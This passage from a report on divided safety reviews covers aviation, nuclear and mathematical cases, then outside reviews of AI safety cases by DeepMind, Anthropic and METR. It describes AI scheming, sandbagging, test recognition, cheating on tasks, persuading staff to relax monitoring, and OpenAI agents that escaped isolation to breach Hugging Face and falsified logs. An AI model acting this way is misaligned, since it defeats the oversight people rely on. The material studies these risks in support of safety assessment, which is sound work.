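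The customer and its independent adviser both approved the manufacturer's work based on what BAE had said in the meetings, so the two failures had a common cause. The adviser's signature made it look as if someone independent had confirmed the customer's judgment, but it added no examination of H73. Reading the reports would probably have revealed the problem, because many of the open hazards carried vague recommendations for further work.

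Haddon-Cave concludes that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have prevented the accident. He already knew where the fire had started, and such knowledge makes any oversight look more obvious. But H73 was on BAE's own list, so finding it took no unusual foresight. BAE contested a different point, saying in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* that the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined".

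The review also blames the Ministry of Defence's management. A drive to cut costs by 20 percent in five years had turned attention from airworthiness to financial targets, and repeated reorganisation had made the project team's job harder. Better instructions to reviewers would not have fixed these problems. The Military Aviation Authority (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. The government set up the authority as a new regulator in April 2010, but turned down a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". The regulator's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

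### The 737 MAX: a function that no review covered as a whole

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had activated. MCAS pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It depends on a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

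The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, asked an international team to examine how it had done so. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on the approval. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports the team's findings.

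Boeing had presented the MAX as a modification of an earlier 737, so many of the documents it sent to the FAA were revisions of older ones. The description of MCAS was spread across several of the documents. Some FAA staff had heard of the function, but the information reached "disconnected groups", none of which could easily see what it meant for the aircraft.

| Group | What it received | What it lacked |
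|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers | Scattered descriptions, and a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design | The function's structure, inputs and limits, and the detailed assumptions, which were in Boeing's internal papers |
| Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA | A large share of the approvals, eventually including safety documents on MCAS | Freedom from pressure, and easy contact with FAA engineers |
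| The FAA board that evaluated pilot training | A draft crew manual from which the information on MCAS had gone | Full awareness of the function |

Aviation authorities commonly delegate work in this way because manufacturers have experts that regulators lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review does not consider this unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stays involved. But about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45, including 24 engineers. The office covered the 747, 767, 777 and 787 as well as the 737, with two technical staff for each programme. The FAA initially delegated about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, and more as the work went on.

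Boeing employees acting for the FAA had to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing first. They could call an FAA engineer to clarify a documented method, but then had to submit a summary of the conversation to their own organisation. The review's members saw signs of undue pressure on these employees and believe that FAA involvement in approving MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, though nobody can test that.

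#### How the design changed and the assessment stayed the same

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, where the aircraft might not otherwise have met the handling rules. During flight tests, the company found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to deal with this.

| Version of the software requirements | What changed | Safety assessment |
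|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only | Done |
| D | Boeing added low-speed values during flight tests | Not updated |
| E | The version in the certified aircraft | Not updated |

Boeing did not repeat the assessment for low speed because it considered high speed the critical case. It also did not update its analysis of how failures combine across the aircraft when it added MCAS. The worst sensor failure in that analysis was the loss of one angle sensor together with a false reading from the other, which was already catastrophic without MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from a single sensor much more dangerous, and a reviewer who looked only at the worst case would not see this.

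The rules had a similar gap. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it must examine the change and the areas that the change affects. The angle sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so the procedure did not require the manufacturer to examine how they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends adding "areas affecting a change" to what must be examined. In terms of the contracts between modules described earlier, the sensors' module had not changed, but another module now required more of it.

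Boeing also relied on pilots to deal with a false activation. FAA guidance for test flights typically allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The international team found no studies to support the guidance. Research on airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, and a test pilot knows which fault is coming, unlike a crew on an ordinary flight. Boeing also assumed that pilots would restore the stabiliser after each activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. This assumption did not appear to hold in either accident.

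Nobody tested these assumptions against all the other effects of a false sensor reading in the cockpit, such as setting off other warnings. Boeing had not listed MCAS among the functions that needed assessment under the rule on equipment used by the crew, so human-factors specialists designed no tests for it. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The international team thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out to the FAA.

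The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. In a report written by the majority party's staff, it blamed faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). JURIST lists a "culture of concealment" among the report's main findings. The committee's investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, and that several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the result but did not pass it on.

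The two inquiries support different remedies. If the problem was fragmentation, a single complete description of MCAS and one person responsible for reading it might have been enough, but if people held back bad news, that description would have omitted it too. The evidence supports both explanations, and the two problems reinforce each other because an omission is harder to notice when the information is already scattered across documents. For the redesigned software, the FAA appointed a separate team of safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

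### Generic design assessment: dividing a nuclear review on purpose

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides its reviews much more deliberately. It gives its inspectors written principles for assessing safety cases, covering how an operator produces and manages a safety case and what the case should contain. Other principles cover hazards from neighbouring facilities and interactions between facilities on the same site.

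Since 2007, ONR (or its predecessor) and the Environment Agency have offered a voluntary process called generic design assessment. It lets a company get a judgment on a reactor design, and learn about any objections, before anyone has chosen a site or started to build.

The company submits a safety case for one fixed version of the design. ONR divides it into about twenty topics, such as fault analysis, control systems, structural integrity, chemistry, human factors and security. Specialist inspectors examine each topic in increasing detail and write a report on it. They can raise three kinds of concern:

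- **A regulatory query** asks the company to explain or supply something.
- **A regulatory observation** identifies a possible shortfall that needs new work, and the company has to publish a plan for resolving it.
- **A regulatory issue** identifies a shortfall serious enough to prevent approval.

Many concerns involve several topics. During the assessment of the EPR, a reactor from the French companies EDF and Areva, inspectors objected to its computer systems. One system ran the reactor from day to day and a separate safety system shut it down in an emergency, but the two were so closely connected that a fault in one might disable the other. The British, French and Finnish regulators issued a joint public statement about this in November 2009. The designers agreed to let data flow only outwards from the safety system and to add a backup that did not use computers. Control-system specialists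 raised the problem, but it mattered to everyone whose fault analysis assumed that a backup would work when the main system failed. ONR also wrote a separate report on cross-cutting topics for the EPR, which made someone responsible for such questions.

#### What the combined decision covers

If the inspectors are satisfied, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation for safety and security, and the Environment Agency issues its own statement on environmental protection. ONR's confirmation lasts ten years and applies only to the fixed version of the design. It comes with a list of findings that the future operator must resolve, and the operator still needs a site licence and permission to build. The confirmation is close to a conditional sign-off on the whole reactor. In December 2011 ONR gave the EPR an interim confirmation with 31 issues outstanding, and withheld the full one for a year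 until the companies had resolved them.

The inspectors can see commercial secrets and security-sensitive material. The public gets ONR's reports and a version of the safety case with this material removed, and can send comments to the company, which has to answer them. Outsiders can therefore follow the inspectors' reasoning but cannot check all of it. The people who combine the topic reports can still ask to see the evidence, which gives them a more complete view than anyone in the FAA had of MCAS.

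All this takes a long time. The table covers the first four designs to finish the full process.

| Design | Assessment | Built in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| EPR (EDF and Areva) | 2007–2012 | Under construction |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007–2017, including a pause of about three years | No |
| ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | 2013–2017 | No |
| HPR1000 (China General Nuclear and EDF) | 2017–2022 | No |

The regulators charge the company for their time, and their fees for a large reactor run to tens of millions of pounds. The company also pays its own engineers. The government gave Holtec about £30 million and GE Hitachi about £34 million to help get their small reactors through the process, which gives some idea of the cost.

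Critics in industry think that Britain gets too little for this. EDF said in 2024 that British regulations had required 7,000 changes to the EPR design for Hinkley Point C, the first British station to use it, and had added 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. That count comes from the company building the station, which is late and over budget, and it doesn't show which changes made the reactor safer. In November 2025, a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton described British nuclear regulation as too complex and too averse to risk, and proposed a commission that would make a single decision on behalf of all the regulators involved. The taskforce was criticising the whole system of permits and planning, of which generic design assessment is one part, but its criticism is relevant to any divided review. Each specialist can add a requirement in her own field,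 and unless someone is responsible for the total, nobody has to ask whether the combined requirements are worth their cost.

It is harder to say whether the process makes reactors safer, because no British reactor that went through it had started up by late 2026. Inspectors did find a serious interaction between parts of the EPR's computer systems and had it removed before construction, but nobody can count the interactions they missed.

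### The Kepler conjecture: 99 percent certain

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent (π/√18). In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined some 300 pages of text with about three gigabytes of computer code and data. The text reduced the problem to a very large number of cases, and the computer ruled them out.

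*Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They ran a seminar on Hales's proof and worked on it for about four years. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in future.

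MacPherson also explained where the 99 percent came from. The referees had checked many individual statements, spending weeks on some, and found each one correct. They inferred their figure from this sample. Sampling is a sensible way to judge the general quality of a long argument, since a careless author would have failed some of the checks. It is a less reliable way to tell whether the whole argument holds together, because a sample will usually miss a single false step.

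The *Annals* considered printing a warning that the referees had not fully checked the computer work. But it published a version of the mathematical argument in 2005 without the warning, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. Readers of the *Annals* paper could easily have assumed that the referees had checked everything.

Hales was not content with this and in 2003 started Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof by computer. It used proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A person who trusts the small core program that applies these rules can accept the proof without understanding it. The project finished in August 2014, and Hales and 21 colleagues described it in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). One part of the calculation took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

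This settled the mathematical question for practical purposes. The conjecture is true unless the core software, the hardware or the formal statement is at fault. People still had to do some of the reviewing:

- **They had to read the final statement.** The computer proves whatever its users write down, so someone has to confirm that the formal definitions of "packing" and "density" mean what Kepler meant.
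- **They had to check a join.** The team worked mainly in one proof assistant, HOL Light, but proved the list of possible arrangements complete in another, Isabelle. Someone had to carry that result across by hand and make sure both programs meant the same thing by it.
- **They had to check that nobody had slipped in an extra assumption.** Different people had proved different parts, sometimes in separate runs of the software.

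These tasks are much smaller than the original review and resemble the work of an integrating reviewer. The machine checked the reasoning inside each part, which had exhausted the referees, so people only had to check the definitions and the connections between parts.

The computer also checked a different proof from the one the referees had read. Hales had reorganised the argument to make it easier to formalise, and he and his colleagues had published a list of errors in the original. So the result does not show that every step of the 1998 version was sound. It also does not show that 99 percent was the right figure, because the theorem would be just as true if the referees had said 80 percent, and one outcome is not enough to distinguish a good estimate from a lucky one.

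Reviewers could use a proof assistant only for claims in a safety case that people can state exactly, such as a property of the sandbox's access rules. It could not confirm that staff will answer an alert at night.

### Why disasters are a poor sample of reviews

Investigators spent years on the Nimrod and the 737 MAX because people died. Hardly anyone re-examines the files of an aircraft that flies safely, so the record contains detailed accounts of flawed reviews with bad outcomes and very few of flawed reviews that did no harm.

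This limits what we can learn about causes from the cases. If investigators found scattered documents in nine out of ten reviews that ended in disaster, but also in nine out of ten successful reviews, the finding would not help explain what goes wrong. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's covering letter, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years. Regulators delegated widely throughout that period and manufacturers routinely modified old designs, so these practices must have been present in many approvals that never led to an accident.

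The Nimrod and MAX disasters show that an independent adviser can sign without reading, and that a safety assessment can fall two versions behind the software it describes. A company can look for both problems in its own files without knowing how common they are, and checking whether each approval names the current version takes very little effort. These cases can't be used to estimate how often divided reviews fail. They also don't show that an undivided review would have done better, because nobody tried one on either aircraft.

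Generic design assessment and the Kepler proof provide some useful evidence because people recorded how those reviews worked without waiting for a failure. But they are only two examples, and in both, reviewers had years to examine something that did not change. A regulator could produce more useful evidence by randomly choosing some uneventful approvals and examining them as closely as the international team examined MCAS.

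## Published reviews of AI safety cases and risk reports

Outside reviewers have examined the safety arguments of several AI companies, and some have published detailed accounts of their methods. One team analysed a safety case from Google DeepMind using little more than public documents. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed three documents by Anthropic, with access to confidential material each time. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on an incident at OpenAI that had produced far more text than they could read.

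### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. An inability argument does not require showing that the model has good goals, which is harder. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the argument and their review of it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

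The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth here means evading oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. Situational awareness means knowing basic facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. DeepMind supports this branch with published research and its own analysis of threats.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supports this branch with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

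If both branches are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind could even be wrong about the model's stealth and still be right overall, provided that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm. The reviewers thought that one ability could be enough. A model without situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

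### How six people divided the review

The team's six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, had helped to develop.

After some background reading, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts before hearing the others' views. Together, these lists contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance recognised more of these problems, though this is only the team's impression. In the experiments on requirements documents, by contrast, professionals found fewer faults than students.

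The team then split into parallel work streams. Two members checked the logic. Each listed the defeaters in one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. The published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk from those ten nor explained why it was acceptable.

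Other members looked for counterexamples, read the research that DeepMind cited, weighed the test results, and traced ways the model could cause severe harm. The paper did not describe the system that DeepMind was calling safe, so they made their own description, with eleven components in four layers.

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets the task; the person who reviews the work and can intervene |
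| Orchestration | The software that runs the model as an agent; the assembly of its instructions and context; its memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; monitors; logs; incident response |

According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests mainly examined the language model. When the system is in use, its other components could supply some of what the model lacks. An agent can learn about its surroundings from its instructions and build up that knowledge in its memory over many sessions. The software around the model can also combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. The reviewers had limited information, so their diagram may not match how Google runs Gemini, but it shows which questions testing the model alone leaves open.

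### What the reviewers found

Some of the problems were that DeepMind's claims were unclear. The top-level claim in its diagram of the argument is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. DeepMind wrote that the safety case applied to internal deployment, but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

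The reviewers found the first branch poorly supported. It relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind supports this claim with little more than an analogy with employees. As a counterexample, they cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code.

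CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, but they show that ordinary checks can miss a single disastrous change, and a saboteur could exploit that weakness without much stealth. The saboteur would still need to know which change would do the damage, so the examples weaken DeepMind's claim about stealth more than its claim about situational awareness.

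The reviewers' analysis of accidents inside an AI company addresses both claims. In one scenario, an employee sets up a test sandbox and mistakenly gives the agent a powerful account and open internet access. The agent can then reach real systems without working out where it is or evading anyone. DeepMind's top-level claim, as written, covers this scenario, though DeepMind could reply that it isn't scheming.

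The second branch depends on the tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests all measured whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model does badly at the abilities these tests measure, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack stealth or situational awareness in use.

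They published no probabilities for any of this because the tests overlap and the estimates needed are highly subjective. The two members who weighed the evidence said the exercise made them examine it from different angles, though the results were not directly useful.

The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case can combine doubts from different work streams and does not have to show that harm will happen.

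1. **The tests cannot show that the abilities are absent.** A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Systems that can cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and nobody can demonstrate that by testing a black box alone.
2. **The argument relies on human oversight that it does not describe.** AI agents work faster than employees, many copies can share one fault, and together they may produce more than people can review.
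3. **Tests of the product are not enough.** In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, companies also have to provide evidence about their processes and organisation.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they would apply to a real deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the safety case as research, it never set out to provide many of the missing items, such as a hazard log and risk targets. But the company cites the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its testing, so readers could reasonably take it as more than research.

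### Doubts that nobody followed up

At the end of the project, the team went back to the lists that members had written after their first reading. Four significant doubts had not received the attention they deserved:

- The safety case considers whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, though the ability may be partial.
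- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind calls its argument an inability argument but relies on human oversight, which belongs to an argument that safeguards would control the model.

The reviewers say they might have developed these points with more time. The way they divided the work may also have contributed to the omission. The confusion between inability and control affects the whole argument, so a reviewer responsible for one branch had little reason to pursue it. The team rediscovered these doubts only because it had kept the original lists.

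The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They therefore spent much of their time reconstructing a hazard analysis and a system description that may already exist inside DeepMind. They say that with closer contact they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for what was missing. They describe their paper as a first response in what should be a longer exchange.

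The review team also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the developer's bias towards its own argument. This is a good way to find doubts, but it gives readers little idea of how likely the model is to cause harm. The team gave no overall estimate of confidence or risk because it thought such an estimate makes sense only once an argument is logically sound. It also said that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind.

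### METR's review of the pilot report

Anthropic avoids the term "safety case" for its own documents. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, published by FAR.AI, an Anthropic speaker explains that in other industries the term implies rigorous methods based on decades of statistics, which AI safety does not have. Anthropic's first "risk report", about 60 pages long, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic (2025) called it a pilot because its safety policy did not yet require such a report for these models.

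Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the report's whole argument. METR read the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about its capabilities. It agreed that the risk was very low and accepted the redactions, which were small, marked in the text, and mostly about how Anthropic trains its models. The only redacted details that mattered to METR's judgment concerned how far Opus 4's capabilities could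 exceed those of earlier models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of evidence it had shared about this.

METR was least convinced by the claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but hiding a bad motive may not be a complex task, since a model could learn during training not to mention it. The model could also learn to recognise tests and behave well in them without showing why. METR still thought this unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, given the model's limited abilities.

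#### A checklist answer that turned out to be wrong

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which METR's judgment would depend. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about bad intentions in its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

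The coding agent's monitor depends on the same kind of assumption about training. Anthropic's first answer was an attestation that appears to have been an honest mistake. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but by publication it had managed to speak to only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

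#### The internal review

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which was separate from the team that wrote the report, also reviewed it. The reviewers had access to the same information as the report's authors and checked their facts. Both reviews endorsed the conclusion but raised concerns about particular arguments and the quality of some evidence. Anthropic said in its announcement that the report's authors largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every concern, and could have settled some disagreements with more time. The company preferred to publish without waiting for agreement.

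METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it began its own. This probably helped METR ask better questions, but it also made the two reviews less independent. Their findings are therefore unsuitable for a capture-recapture estimate, and their agreement is weaker evidence that their conclusions are correct.

Anthropic revised the report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

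### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the draft of 11 February. Anthropic revised the draft in response, and the March version of the review covers the revised draft. METR published both versions of the review and explained how they differ.

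METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and a draft of another internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR broadly accepted the five redactions, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage and should have added an operational security label to another. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

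The report rests on four general claims. METR judged them as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
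| The model's limits, with monitoring and security, make ambitious harmful action very difficult | Agree | Agree |
| Conclusion: the risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR's judgment on training improved because it dropped an objection. Anthropic had at first argued as though dangerous goals would arise mainly during reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that other stages of training could produce them too. METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues between the versions but did not change its verdict on the overall risk.

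METR's uncertainty about whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals makes the test results much less reassuring. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. For example, the model cheated in more than 10 percent of runs on one set of METR's software tasks. METR also saw little evidence that put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It accepted the conclusion partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about risk, but it did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

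Private correspondence sometimes made METR more confident and sometimes less. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments. A specialist who reviewed only the side-task experiments would have had no reason to mention the second worry, even though it affects the rest of the report.

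METR recommended that Anthropic extend the monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent.

### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argues that there is very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR agrees with the conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate. There were no individual redactions to judge. METR saw an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI progress, and the questions from a staff survey that served as the main evidence.

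Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company reported that none of them believed it could. METR found several weaknesses:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent. All 16 could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 49 percent.
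- The title of the survey named the capability threshold in question, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and did not do the same with the other eleven.
- One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards.

METR's March review of the sabotage report said that all five had changed their answers. METR learned that this was wrong only when it received details of the follow-up for this later review, which shows that a reviewer who sees only a summary can repeat its mistakes without knowing it.

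METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would show signs of automation before other dangerous fields did. METR thought this likely, but it lacked the expertise in biological and chemical weapons or cybersecurity to investigate properly, and said it was uncertain whether the argument was sufficient. It did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it clearly states that its approval is therefore partial.

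METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey, so METR also wrote an updated review based on the changes it expected. METR advises readers to use the original review, and promised another if the published changes affected its opinion.

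Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if either was never published.

### Criticising an argument and making one

METR distinguishes between assessing a developer's claims and making its own assessment, which might consider different threats or use different methods. In its Anthropic reviews, it mainly assessed Anthropic's claims. For a sabotage report, it started from Anthropic's definition of sabotage and list of pathways, then judged how well the argument supported the conclusion. In *Frontier Risk Report*, METR (2026) made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside four companies.

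A review can reject a developer's evidence and still accept its conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research section did this, accepting the conclusion on other grounds, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of uneventful use. Anyone who hears only that "METR agrees" will probably assume that Anthropic's argument was good enough. The difference matters for the next model, because a sound argument may carry over if its assumptions still hold, but the tests and uneventful use of Opus 4.6 will not show that a more capable model is safe.

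Either kind of assessment depends on what the developer shares. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Such reviews are still optional. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

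### Seventy thousand messages in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. The investigators were examining long logs rather than a safety case, but safety case reviewers may soon face the same problem, because the logs behind a claim about an agent's conduct can be just as long.

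The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading these at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, more than the 180 hours that three people would have if they worked ten hours a day for six days. The team also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions.

The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. One automated classifier was so poor at distinguishing two kinds of cheating that they combined the categories in their results. Until the third visit, the investigators themselves thought that a term in many of the messages referred to a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.

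Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The data that OpenAI first supplied were also incomplete. After the investigators pointed this out in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing at the end.

A company that used AI agents to check the logs of its coding agent would face the same difficulties, and if both were versions of one model, they might also make errors for the same reason. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important checks and to have people verify the results. People can most easily verify what the AI analysts report. To find out what the analysts overlooked, someone has to read a random sample of the records or plant known examples of misconduct.

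The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation, including the causes in training and whether the proposed fixes would work, could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

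In the table below, the figures for METR's three reviews are calendar time, because METR does not give its working hours.

| Review | Scope | Access | Effort | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues on DeepMind's safety case | The whole published argument | Public documents; one clarification; comments on a draft | Six people, about four person-months | Important gaps; tests give weak support for safety in use |
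| METR on Anthropic's pilot report | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, written answers, one formal interview | About ten weeks | Agrees that risk is very low; 3 significant issues |
| Anthropic's internal team on the pilot report | The same report | The same information as its authors | In parallel with METR | Endorses the conclusion, with concerns about argument and evidence |
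| METR on the Opus 4.6 report | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | About three weeks, two versions | Agrees that risk is very low but not negligible; uncertain about one of four main claims |
| METR on automated research | One section of a longer report | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | About seven weeks, two versions | Agrees with the conclusion; finds the report's evidence inadequate |
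| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face incident | Agents' behaviour, mainly over one week | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Three people, six days on site | Account of what the agents did and why; no verdict on OpenAI's remedies |

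## What outside reviewers may see and publish

An AI company that invites an outside reviewer can restrict her in four ways:

- It can keep some evidence from her.
- It can show her evidence that she may not publish, so that her readers have to trust her summary.
- It can decide which employees she may question.
- It can forbid her to tell other reviewers what she has found.

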